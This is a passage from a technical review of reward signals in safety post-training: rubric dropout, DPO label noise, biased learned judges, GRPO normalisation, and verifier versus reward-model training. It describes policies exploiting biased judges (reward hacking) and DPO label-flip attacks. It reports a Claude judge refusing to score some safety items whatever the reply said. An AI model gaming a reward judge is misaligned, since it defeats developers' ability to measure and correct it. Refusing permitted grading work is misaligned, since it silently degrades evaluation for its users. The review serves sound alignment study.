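Dropout hardly changed the peak but slowed the decline that followed. On science questions, it also reduced the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the gold judge rejected, from 37.3% to 29.5%. The benefit was less consistent for smaller models. Removing half the criteria did not improve the smallest model's late average on medical questions.

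The science model trained with 50% dropout still fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points for the model trained without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have produced a better model than continuing with dropout, but a developer needs a trustworthy second judge to identify the peak. Yang and colleagues put the price of their second judge at about twenty times that of the training judge, which is affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every reply.

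Rubrics often contain overlapping criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria all reward clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a block, which raises that chance to 50%, and the gold score improved further. Neither version can supply a missing criterion. If the traveller's rubric has no criterion about invented figures, a policy that adds them will not lose reward for doing so at any step.

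## What does unequal reliability do to preference training?

Verifiers and learned judges both make mistakes, but judges make more, even with a detailed rubric. The harm to training depends less on the number of mistakes than on their pattern. Random errors weaken training but still leave it moving in the right direction, while errors that all favour the same sort of reply push the model towards that sort of reply. Much of the evidence comes from mathematics and other general post-training, but several experiments used DPO to train models specifically for safety.

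### Random errors weaken the lesson

Suppose that 90% of competent labellers would prefer the careful reply to the timetable for skipping doses, and that chance then flips a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels. The careful reply can win a label in two ways. Either a labeller prefers it and the label survives, or a labeller prefers the timetable and the label flips. If $P$ is the true preference, the probability that a label favours the careful reply is

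$$P' = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon(1-P) = (1-2\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon$$

*ROPO* (2024) proves that the policy with the lowest DPO loss on such data has this preference. DPO expresses a preference as a gap between two rewards, which under the Bradley-Terry model is the log-odds $\ln\big(P'/(1-P')\big)$. For $P = 0.9$, the log-odds are 2.20 with clean labels, 2.03 when 2% of labels flip, and 1.05 when 20% do. They stay positive while $\varepsilon$ is below one half. If a developer trains on verifier-made pairs with 2% errors and judge-made pairs with 20% errors in the same run, the policy learns the verifier's preferences about twice as strongly as the judge's, but in both cases it still favors the response that clean labels would favor.

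This assumes many labels for each kind of comparison. Real datasets often have only one label per pair, and a policy trained on one long enough can fit the wrong labels as closely as the right ones.

In practice, random label flips often do little harm to the trained policy. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) trained models with DPO on a planning task. As the share of flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%, the factor $1-2\varepsilon$ halved, but the model's win rate against a fixed competitor fell only from 83.0% to 79.6%. Flips may do more harm in safety data. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, a widely used set of safety preference pairs, and found that ordinary DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

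The same factor governs reinforcement learning, where it appeared earlier as $1-\rho_0-\rho_1$. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the researchers had reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, which the formula does not predict.

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduced a loss for this purpose, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) writes as

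$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The second term subtracts what the flipped labels are expected to contribute. Averaged over the random flips, the whole expression equals the DPO loss on clean labels. The correction increases the estimation error by a factor of order $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, which is 1.04 at a flip rate of 2% and 1.67 at 20%. At 50% the denominator is zero and the labels contain no information. The correction also assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, which is not true of a judge that favors polished responses.

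### Systematic errors can reverse it

Suppose the judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ to the reward of any polished reply, and only the timetable is polished. If the careful reply is truly better by $\Delta$, the judge's labels will prefer it with log-odds of $\Delta - b$. The comparison below shows the two kinds of error for $\Delta = 2.20$, which corresponds to the 90% preference above.

| Labels | Share favouring the careful reply | Log-odds the policy learns |
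|---|---|---|
| Clean | 90% | +2.20 |
| 2% flipped at random | 88% | +2.03 |
| 20% flipped at random | 74% | +1.05 |
| Bonus of 1 for polish | 77% | +1.20 |
| Bonus of 3 for polish | 31% | −0.80 |

A small bonus looks much like noise. Once the bonus exceeds the true difference, training favors the worse reply, and more data only strengthens that error. The table assumes that the judge's choices vary a little. A judge that always picks the reply with the higher score would choose the timetable every time.

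A judge's overall accuracy doesn't show whether its errors are random or systematic. A judge that errs on a random 5% of pairs and one that errs only on the 5% that contain a polished timetable are both 95% accurate, but only the second trains the policy to write timetables.

Experiments with verifiable tasks show the same contrast. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), moderate random noise slowed training but barely changed the final result, while systematic false positives did lasting damage. A verifier that accepted approximately right answers was accepting nearly all wrong answers by about step 50, and training stalled because almost every response earned a reward. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", performance collapsed to near zero. False negatives triggered by an answer's format only delayed training, because the policy first dropped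 that format and then learned normally.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) held the total amount of noise fixed and varied its type. Errors that depended on the policy's own outputs did substantially more harm than independent ones, and rewarding wrong answers did much more harm than failing to reward right ones. This suggests that a safety judge does more harm by approving a dangerous reply than by rejecting a safe one, although false rejections also do harm, as in the case of the models that learned to answer "I don't know".

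An attacker can exploit the difference. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who chooses which labels to flip in order to move DPO towards a chosen policy. Its defences remove or down-weight the pairs that most influence training. A biased judge's errors are also concentrated on particular pairs, though not by design.

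### What group normalisation does to the two signals

Developers can train one policy with both kinds of feedback by mixing multiple-choice questions and open requests in the same batch. GRPO then changes their relative influence. The argument here is derived from the GRPO formula, not from experiments.

Suppose the policy answers the four-option question four times and the verifier returns 0, 1, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the advantages are −1, +1, −1, +1. On the open request, a judge scores four replies 0.90, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.91. The mean is 0.905 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are again −1, +1, −1, +1. The two updates are equally strong, even though the verifier's scores separate right answers from wrong ones and the judge's may reflect only a bias toward certain wording.

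*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two responses, normalisation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. Preference pairs also lose the size of the difference, because a label records only which response scored higher.

A verifier's 0/1 rewards limit this stretching. In a group of eight, their standard deviation is zero if all the rewards are equal and otherwise lies between 0.33 and 0.5. Graded rewards have no such minimum. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trained recommendation models on the averaged votes of up to 40 people and shows that an answer with a single vote can receive the same advantage as a unanimous choice. One such run diverged, but another trained normally with a control on length, and the paper treats the amplification as a worst case.

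If the tiny differences in the judge's scores are random, they cancel out over many groups and only make training noisier. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on this noise that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. If the differences come from a consistent bias, they don't cancel out, and the policy keeps moving towards whatever the judge scores slightly higher.

The verifier's signal, on the other hand, fades as the policy learns. If all the answers are correct, every advantage is zero. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, with a verifier, the update from a question scales with the standard deviation of its group. If a share $m$ of the group is correct, the average size of an advantage, ignoring its sign, is

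$$2\sqrt{m(1-m)}$$

If the judge's scores follow a bell curve, the corresponding figure is about 0.8, however narrow the curve is. The table applies this to groups of eight responses.

| Chance that the policy picks B | Groups with both right and wrong answers | Average advantage, verifier | Average advantage, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 0.93 | about 0.8 |
| 75% | 90% | 0.76 | about 0.8 |
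| 90% | 57% | 0.42 | about 0.8 |
| 99% | 8% | 0.05 | about 0.8 |

In a batch split evenly between the two formats, the judge's share of the total advantage would rise from about 46% to about 94% as the policy mastered the questions. The actual balance also depends on response length and how often the developer adds new questions. A judge that gives only whole marks will often produce ties, and a group of tied responses also provides no training signal. But averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, as Liu and colleagues did, makes exact ties rare. Even when a policy has almost reached the maximum mark, differences in the second decimal place would produce full-sized advantages.

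Some of this fading is desirable, because a policy that always picks B has nothing more to learn from the question. The verifier's signal would also return if training on open requests damaged the policy's multiple-choice answers, because mixed groups would reappear. However, the verifier checks only the answer letter, so it puts no direct pressure on the replies that the judge is shaping.

Adding the two rewards together does not solve the problem. Suppose each response contains a letter and an explanation, and a developer who distrusts the judge sets the reward to the verifier's score plus one tenth of the judge's. In a group of four responses, the verifier's score dominates while some letters are wrong. Once all four letters are correct, the rewards might be 1.090, 1.091, 1.090 and 1.091, and normalisation cancels the small weight, turning them into −1, +1, −1 and +1. *The Dark Room in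 the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same cancellation for an auxiliary reward in the training of software agents.

### Which design choices avoid this?

The simplest remedy is to leave out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does. The verifier's advantages in the example are then ±0.5 and the judge's ±0.005. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, made this change on the grounds that the division amplifies noise in finely graded rewards. Without the division, though, a judge that marks from 0 to 9 could easily overwhelm a verifier that gives 0 or 1, so the developer has to put their rewards on a common scale first. The division also reduces the variance of the updates and makes training more stable, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) explains.

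A developer could also divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which stays large as long as some groups differ clearly, or raise the constant $\epsilon$ in the denominator. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the judge's advantages in the example shrink to ±0.09 while the verifier's stay at ±0.91.

When one response earns several rewards, *GDPO* (2026) normalises each separately before adding them. *Two is better than one* (2026) found that this prevented a reward with a larger scale from dominating another. Separate normalisation still stretches small differences in the judge's scores to the standard scale, but the developer can apply the weights afterwards. A judge with a weight of one tenth then contributes ±0.1, whether or not the multiple-choice letters are all correct.

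With any of these choices, the verifier gives no training signal on a question that the policy always answers correctly. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) considers adding artificial failures to these all-correct groups of answers. Adding one failure to eight correct answers gives each correct answer an advantage of +0.33, but the paper warns that larger advantages do not lead to better performance.

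### Correct labels that teach the wrong lesson

In safety training, a label can correctly identify the better reply and still teach the policy something useless, because the two replies usually differ in more than their safety.

In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained six open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with DPO on the same 10,000 safety prompts, varying only the source of the preference pairs. In some datasets, the rejected reply came from the model in training, and the preferred reply came either from a stronger model or from an existing dataset of model-written replies chosen by people. In others, a reward model picked the best and worst from a pool of replies. They then sent each model harmful requests from AdvBench, a jailbreaking test. GPT-4o rated 100 replies from 1 to 5, and a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the average and range over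 the six models.

| Source of the preference pairs | Successful attacks | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reply preferred by people, against the model's own | 57% | 31–69% |
| Larger open model's reply, against the model's own | 55% | 33–69% |
| GPT-4o's reply, against the model's own | 54% | 30–66% |
| Best and worst from six similar-sized models | 28% | 3–45% |
| Original pairs with human labels | 26% | 4–41% |
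| Best and worst from eleven models | 22% | 4–39% |
| Best and worst of the model's own replies | 14% | 1–29% |

The GPT-4o dataset always labels GPT-4o's reply as the preferred one, and these labels were probably right most of the time. The labels in the last row come from a learned judge, which must have made more mistakes because it had to compare replies of similar quality. Yet the judge's labels produced much safer models.

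Wang and colleagues attribute this to style. With the GPT-4o pairs, the DPO loss dropped to nearly zero within a few steps, and a simple linear classifier could separate preferred from rejected replies almost perfectly. A policy can fit such data by learning GPT-4o's style. When both replies come from the model itself, they share a style, so the policy has to learn some other difference, most likely safety. Across all the datasets, the safest models came from pairs that were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that were very hard to separate may have differed little in safety or even had contradictory labels.

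The researchers could not identify the cue. In one dataset built from human-preferred replies, they separately matched the average length of the two sides, cleaned up formatting and filtered for equal relevance. The attack rate moved from 51% to 49%, 60% and 53%, respectively. The cause may also be something other than style. Pairs with a reply from another model differ from the policy's own output in many ways, and DPO may learn less from text the policy would never write.

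The ranking depends on the measure too. AdvBench has an older scoring rule that counts an attack as successful if the reply lacks a standard refusal phrase. The pool of eleven models gave the best results under that rule, with an average attack success rate of 36%, compared with 54% for the models trained on their own replies. The keyword rule is cruder than GPT-4o's ratings because a model can refuse in other words, but those ratings come from a learned judge.

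General benchmarks would not have revealed any of this. When Wang and colleagues used the same methods to build preference pairs from ordinary prompts, scores on five tests of knowledge and reasoning hardly differed between methods.

### Perfect training scores without refusals

DPO can also reach a low loss without changing what a model writes. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes three attempts to make a small Brazilian Portuguese model refuse harmful requests with DPO. The most instructive attempt used pairs the model wrote itself, with a good refusal as the preferred reply and harmful compliance as the rejected one. By the end, training accuracy was close to 100% and the average reward margin was 1.03, but the model refused none of 16 new harmful requests.

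The DPO formula explains how this can happen. "Accuracy" here is the share of pairs in which training has raised the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference policy, so the preferred reply can still be the less likely of the two. With $\beta = 0.1$, a margin of 1.03 means that the log-probability gap shifted by 10.3 in favour of the refusal, which improves its odds against the rejected reply by a factor of about 30,000. The reward of the refusals rose by 0.85, which makes them about 5,000 times more likely than before. A refusal that began with a probability of one in ten billion would still almost never appear. Menezes and colleagues likewise conclude that the training metrics describe two fixed texts, not the first words the model produces when it writes freely.

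A sample of 16 is too small to rule out a refusal rate of up to about 17%. The other two attempts, which used pairs from outside sources, also failed. The model was capable of refusing, though, because ordinary fine-tuning on 1,539 examples of refusals, mixed with helpful and general examples, produced a version that refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests. This is one small model, and DPO has clearly changed the safety of other models, so the result is mainly a warning against relying on the training curve.

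In the same project, Claude graded replies on a Portuguese benchmark but refused to score two of the six safety items, whatever the reply said. The software left these items out and averaged the other four, and eight earlier reports had the same gap. In evaluation, this shrinks the sample without anyone noticing. If a developer used such a judge to label training pairs, it would probably leave out the most sensitive ones, where the policy most needs feedback.

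### Pairs closer to the model's own writing

Style differences and improbable refusals are both reasons to use preferred replies that the policy could plausibly have written. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) argue that stock refusals are a poor target because they bear little relation to the request. In one test, they fine-tuned models to answer harmful prompts with either a fixed refusal or an unrelated fixed sentence. The models learned either one almost perfectly within about 100 steps, which suggests that learning a stock refusal is much like memorising any other string.

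For DPO, Zhang and colleagues had each model write 50 replies to a prompt. A reward model scored their helpfulness and a cost model their harmfulness. The preferred reply combined low harm with high helpfulness, and the rejected reply was usually the most harmful. They compared these pairs with the existing ones in PKU-SafeRLHF. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies on AdvBench right after DPO and after further fine-tuning on harmless instructions.

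| Model | After DPO: existing pairs | After DPO: own replies | After further tuning: existing pairs | After further tuning: own replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.1 | 0.2 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| Alpaca | 66.3 | 58.1 | 86.8 | 84.4 |
| Vicuna | 7.6 | 3.5 | 48.5 | 45.8 |

The new pairs made Alpaca and Vicuna safer immediately, while Mistral had no room to improve. After further tuning, all three were 2 to 4 points safer than with the existing pairs, which Zhang and colleagues present as better retention. But Alpaca and Vicuna lost slightly more safety during that tuning than the versions trained on existing pairs, and ended up safer because they were safer before it began. By the end, at least 45% of each model's replies were harmful, whichever pairs it had trained on.

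Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, tried a similar idea and also softened each pair's label according to how confident a small reward model was. For Llama-2-7B, the average rate of unsafe replies was 25.7% with ordinary DPO, 22.8% with DPO on the newly built pairs, and 21.4% when the labels were also softened, so most of the improvement came from the new pairs.

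A model's own replies therefore seem to make better training pairs, but a learned judge still has to choose between them. Picking an extreme from 50 candidates also has the same selection problem as best-of-$n$ sampling, because any reply the judge badly overrates is likely to become the preferred one.

### Is a learned judge's bias manageable?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation* that replacing the true reward with a learned one in GRPO introduces only "manageable bias". They reason that because GRPO compares replies within a group, a judge that ranks them correctly will push the policy in a useful direction. They add that normalisation cancels any bias the replies share and steadies training when rewards are noisy.

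They tested this on about 7,000 prompts designed to provoke unsafe behaviour. A small reward model scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety from 0 to 1, and GRPO trained Qwen2.5 models on the average, with four replies per prompt and no KL penalty. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 and its overall score from 0.655 to 0.756. Those scores came from the same reward model that had guided the training, so they would have risen even if the policy had been exploiting it. In a more convincing blind comparison of 100 pairs of replies, three people preferred the trained model's reply in 72% of cases and the original model's in 10%. The bias seems to have been manageable in that run.

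The argument is less well supported than the result because it requires the reward model to rank replies correctly, and the model probably did not always do so. It explained 85% of the variance in a validation set. If its errors were independent and normally distributed, it would misrank two replies half a standard deviation apart in true quality about 18% of the time. Replies that one policy writes to the same prompt may well be closer in quality. Li and colleagues could reply that random misranking only weakens the preference signal. The label-flip formula supports this, since a flip rate of 18% still leaves 64% of the signal.

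Even correct ranking doesn't guarantee correct updates. Suppose four replies have true qualities of 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and a judge scores them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.0. The order is right, but training makes the two middle replies less likely because they score below the judge's average, although both are good. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, show that some errors can help by stopping the policy from settling on mediocre replies. They also find that ranking accuracy usually predicts training outcomes less well than measures that account for the harm each error does, and that a reward's usefulness depends heavily on the initial policy and the learning algorithm.

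Subtracting the group's mean cancels only bias that all the replies share. If a judge overrates every reply to medical questions by the same amount, the error disappears completely. But when the judge overrated the polished timetable, it raised the score of only one reply out of four, and normalisation gave that reply the largest advantage in the group. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a policy could exploit a judge that is consistently wrong about certain cases. They also note that advantages can become very large when the scores are nearly equal, but suggest that this may do no harm because all the replies are then about equally good. That holds if the remaining score differences are random, but if they arise because the judge favours stock apologies, training will gradually make such apologies more common.

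Their reward model also stayed frozen while the policy changed, and results on the validation set are weak evidence of how well the reward model judges replies that the policy had not yet learned to write. The blind comparison covers only the finished model, so it cannot show whether quality had already peaked or how much longer training could safely have continued. Li and colleagues expect that a much larger model might find loopholes that a 7-billion-parameter one would miss.

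## Does training on checkable answers improve open-ended ones?

A developer who distrusts learned judges could train the policy only on questions with an answer key and hope that its free text improves too. For the traveller on a blood thinner, this means rewarding option B many times and expecting better replies to her message. In one experiment from general post-training, a model trained on checkable answers was much worse at conversation than one trained with a reward model. In another, training on checkable questions about open-ended text worked slightly better than using a reward model alone, but the recipe still included a reward model.

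### Varying the prompts and the reward separately

Training usually uses verifiers for mathematics and reward models for everyday requests, so simply comparing the two kinds of training cannot show whether the prompts or the reward made the difference. Yin and colleagues varied the prompts and the reward one at a time. Each run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained, and used 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training.

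The prompts came from three pools. The first held competition mathematics problems, and a rule checked the answers. The second held web questions with reference answers, mostly on science and engineering. Answers to these vary more in form, so a small language model compared them with the reference. The third held open chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. A reward model with 8 billion parameters scored whole responses without a reference answer.

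Every run used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method than GRPO. The policy writes one response to each prompt, and a second network predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. With the settings used here, the advantage of token $t$ is

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(x, y_{<t})$$

where $R$ is the reward for the finished response and $V$ is the prediction just before that token. PPO has no group of responses to normalise, so it does not inflate tiny differences between scores in the way that GRPO can.

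| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions | Answer check by a small model | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The MATH500 column gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns give win rates against older GPT-4 models on open-ended requests, with Qwen2-72B-Instruct as the judge. AlpacaEval 2 also corrects for reply length.

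The chat run finished within a point of the verifier run on mathematics, although only 4.4% of the chat run's prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already capture some of what makes an answer correct.

Conversational performance depended on both the training prompts and the reward. With mathematics prompts, replacing the verifier with the reward model added only 4.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, probably because responses to such problems differ little except in the answer. With web questions, the same change added 12.7 points. Among models trained with the reward model, the score rose from 34.3 to 61.2 as the prompts became more open-ended. Training on more checkable questions did not make up the difference. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model trained with the same answer-checking network on 46 times as many web prompts, scored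 30.3.

Neither answer checks nor reward models clearly improved the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Training with the verifier on mathematics left the score at 43.4%, and training on web questions with the answer check lowered it to 38.9%. The chat run reached 49.0%, but chat runs with two smaller reward models reached only 41.9% and 42.9%.

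### How much depends on the starting model?

Verifier training still raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 4.3 to 29.9. Part of this apparent transfer from mathematics to conversation probably came from the model learning to finish its answers. The pretrained model hit the 4,096-token limit on 25.6% of Arena-Hard requests, compared with 3.2% after verifier training.

Yin and colleagues repeated the main runs on a larger pretrained model and on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions. The table gives the AlpacaEval 2 scores.

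| Starting model | Before training | Mathematics with verifier | Chat with reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 14.2 | 35.6 | 63.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 20.8 | 23.3 | 35.1 |

On the two pretrained models, verifier training produced about 45% and 43% of the gain from chat training. On the Llama model it produced only 17%, and it added 1.2 points on Arena-Hard, compared with 19.9 from chat training. The Llama result is the closer guide for developers, who normally begin safety training with a model that already follows instructions, as the Llama model does. However, the result comes from one small model, which also improved less at mathematics from verifier training than the others did.

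In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with another pretrained model, Qwen2.5-3B-Base. Training on 10,000 mathematics problems with a verifier raised its average on five open-ended benchmarks from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on 10,000 open-ended requests with a reward model raised it to 28.8. Random rewards raised it only to 11.0, so extra training alone does not explain the gain from the verifier.

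*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, 2025) also reports that reasoning learned on checkable problems carries over poorly to free-text tasks such as writing essay outlines and planning meals. Bhaskar keeps the long reasoning but trains it on real user requests with a reward model, which added 3 to 7 points on three chat benchmarks.

### Would another judge agree?

Because learned judges can share biases, Yin and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, mark three of the runs again.

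| Run | AlpacaEval 2: Qwen2 | AlpacaEval 2: Gemini | Arena-Hard: Qwen2 | Arena-Hard: Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with verifier | 29.9 | 8.9 | 64.2 | 32.8 |
| Web with answer check | 35.1 | 11.4 | 65.9 | 32.9 |
| Chat with reward model | 61.2 | 21.9 | 79.4 | 40.5 |

The chat run's lead over the mathematics run shrank from 31.3 points to 13.0 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 15.2 to 7.7 on Arena-Hard, but it was still much larger than Gemini's margin of error of about 2 points. The chat run clearly appears to be better, though the size of its lead depends heavily on which judge scores the replies.

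The chat run's typical AlpacaEval reply had 729 tokens, compared with about 440 after verifier training. This difference in length does not explain the chat run's lead, which was still 77.0 to 62.8 on Arena-Hard after Yin and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and formatting.

The 61.2 may be somewhat high. Chat runs with the two smaller reward models scored 54.0 and 53.5, although they matched the original run on Arena-Hard. Both scores are still far above any achieved with the verifier.

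### Using both rewards

A developer can use a verifier for prompts that have an answer key and a reward model for the rest. Yin and colleagues tried this both in a single run, with prompts split evenly between the two kinds, and in two stages of 5,000 prompts each.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and chat together, reward model for both | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
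| Mathematics with verifier and chat with reward model, together | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Web with answer check and chat with reward model, together | 77.6 | 11.4 | 43.6 | 72.9 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Web with answer check, then chat | 80.0 | 14.2 | 50.1 | 81.6 |
| Chat, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
| Chat, then web with answer check | 79.6 | 12.2 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

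Using the verifier instead of the reward model for the mathematics half of a mixed run appears to gain 2.4 points on MATH500 and lose 7.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The MATH500 gain may be chance, because when Yin and colleagues repeated the run that used the reward model for both halves, it scored 80.6 on MATH500 and 14.4 on AIME, about the same as the run with the verifier. The repeated run scored 52.5 on AlpacaEval 2, so the run with the verifier still trailed it by most of the 7.5 points.

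That loss could come from the change in the mathematics reward or from the scaling of the chat rewards. In the runs that mixed rewards, the researchers divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring them closer to the verifier's scale. Two chat replies that the reward model scored 5 points apart then differed by only 0.25, while a right and a wrong answer in mathematics differed by 1. PPO does not rescale rewards prompt by prompt, so the divisor affects how strongly each half of the batch shapes the policy. Runs with several divisors would show how much of the 7.5-point loss comes from the scaling.

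Alternatively, the verifier may have had no effect on conversation. A separate run on about 3,000 chat prompts alone scored 46.4 on AlpacaEval 2, and the mixed run with the verifier scored 46.5. Based on the reported batch sizes, both runs trained on roughly 31,000 chat responses. If so, the mathematics half of the mixed data improved conversation only when the reward model scored the mathematics answers.

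In the two-stage runs, both orders of training lowered scores on AlpacaEval 2. Chat training scored 61.2 when it started from the pretrained model but only 48.8 when it followed verifier training. Training with the verifier after chat lowered the score from 61.2 to 52.2, while training on the broader web questions after chat lowered it by less than a point. These drops did not appear on Arena-Hard, where all four two-stage runs scored between 78.7 and 81.6. Because the benchmarks disagree, it is hard to recommend either order, but developers have a reason to test open replies again after a final stage of training on checkable questions.

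### Turning preference pairs into questions

Yin and colleagues had no run that combined chat prompts with a verifier. The multiple-choice reformulation by Zhang and colleagues at Baidu makes such a run possible by turning preference pairs into questions about which reply is better, with the original label as the answer key.

For the traveller, the policy would see her message and then two replies, the careful one and the timetable for skipping doses, labelled A and B in random order. It would reason about them and write A or B in a marked place. The random order prevents the policy from scoring well by always answering A, but a guess still earns the reward half the time.

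The researchers built about 20,000 such questions from three existing preference datasets, then removed those that the model already answered correctly more than 85% of the time. Removing easy questions saves computation, but it can also increase the proportion of wrong labels. Suppose that 10% of the labels are wrong and that the model reliably picks the better response in half of the pairs. In that half, the filter removes the correctly labelled questions but keeps the mislabelled ones, because the model's answers don't match their labels. Of every 100 questions, 55 remain, and 10 of those, or 18%, are mislabelled.

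Training used GRPO with 16 responses to each question, so a lone response that agrees with a wrong key receives a large advantage, +3.87.

### Answers that became too short

Zhang and colleagues first trained on these multiple-choice questions alone. They report that the model's reasoning on open-ended tasks improved substantially, but that its responses became much shorter, which limited how it could answer. Longer responses earn no extra reward, because a verdict needs only a sentence or two and a letter.

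Their curves show response length during training, when the model gave verdicts in one run and answered ordinary requests in the other. Verdicts are naturally shorter, so the curves alone do not show how short the model's ordinary replies became. The researchers evidently thought the problem serious enough to change the method. A curt reply could still tell the traveller not to stop the drug, but it would leave out the explanation that might change her mind.

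In one example from this stage, the model's verdict also contradicted its explanation. Asked to compare two sets of instructions for making herb tea, the model wrote that the first suited the request better, then gave the letter of the second. The prompt may have contributed, since it asked for a number in one place and a letter in another. Jia and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch far more systematically in image-based problems.

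To restore the length, Zhang and colleagues added a small amount of ordinary training with a reward model. The combined objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[c = y_w]\big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big], \qquad \alpha = 0.1$$

The left-hand average is over the multiple-choice questions, where $c$ is the response the policy chooses and $y_w$ is the preferred one. The right-hand average is over open requests, for which the policy writes full replies and the reward model $r_\phi$ scores them. These requests are a 5% sample of a 20,000-prompt set, or about 1,000 prompts. The weight $\alpha$ multiplies the whole term, so GRPO's normalisation does not cancel it.

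### How large is the gain?

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with training that used a reward model throughout, with the same number of training samples and the same computing budget. They averaged the results over seven benchmarks of conversation, creative writing and instruction-following. For a 14-billion-parameter model that already reasoned before answering, their method scored 3.29 points higher. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the paper's introduction gives a gain of 2.6 points, but the averages in its results table are 31.29 and 28.99, a difference of 2.30.

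The advantage was smaller in other comparisons. It was 1.75 points when both methods drew on the same prompts, and 0.50 points for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which does not reason at length before it answers. The researchers ran each benchmark four times, which reduces the noise in testing but does not show how much the result would vary if they repeated the training, so the half-point difference could easily be chance.

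The average is also an awkward measure because it combines a benchmark scored out of 10 with others scored out of 100. Language models judge most of the benchmarks. The comparison used a different reward model from the one Yin and colleagues used, and a stronger one might have closed the gap. The converted questions therefore appear competitive with one particular reward model, and perhaps somewhat better for models that reason.

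### Can judging teach a model to write?

The method assumes that a policy that learns to recognise good replies will also write better ones. Other work partly supports this. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) compared training a model to produce answers, to critique them, and to do both. Training on critique alone significantly improved the model's own answers, but by far less than training on answers did, and training on both worked best.

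*LLaVA-Critic-R1* (2025) applied a method similar to Baidu's to a model that reads images. The researchers removed the written explanations from about 40,000 pairs of responses, then trained the model to say which response in each pair was better, or that the two were tied, in a form that code could check. The model also became better at answering questions itself on a wide range of tasks.

These results help reconcile the two main experiments. Both verifiers returned a 0 or a 1, but Yin and colleagues' verifier rewarded correct answers to problems, from which the policy learned little about what makes a reply to a user good. Baidu's verifier rewarded correct judgments of replies to users, which is much closer to the skill that the benchmarks measure.

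The Baidu result still depends on judgement, but that judgement is made when the dataset is labelled rather than during training. Fixed labels have an advantage over a learned judge because the policy cannot gradually corrupt them by writing text that the labeller never saw. But the policy also learns to treat any preference the labels share, such as one for polish, as correct. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method can amplify the biases of preference data.

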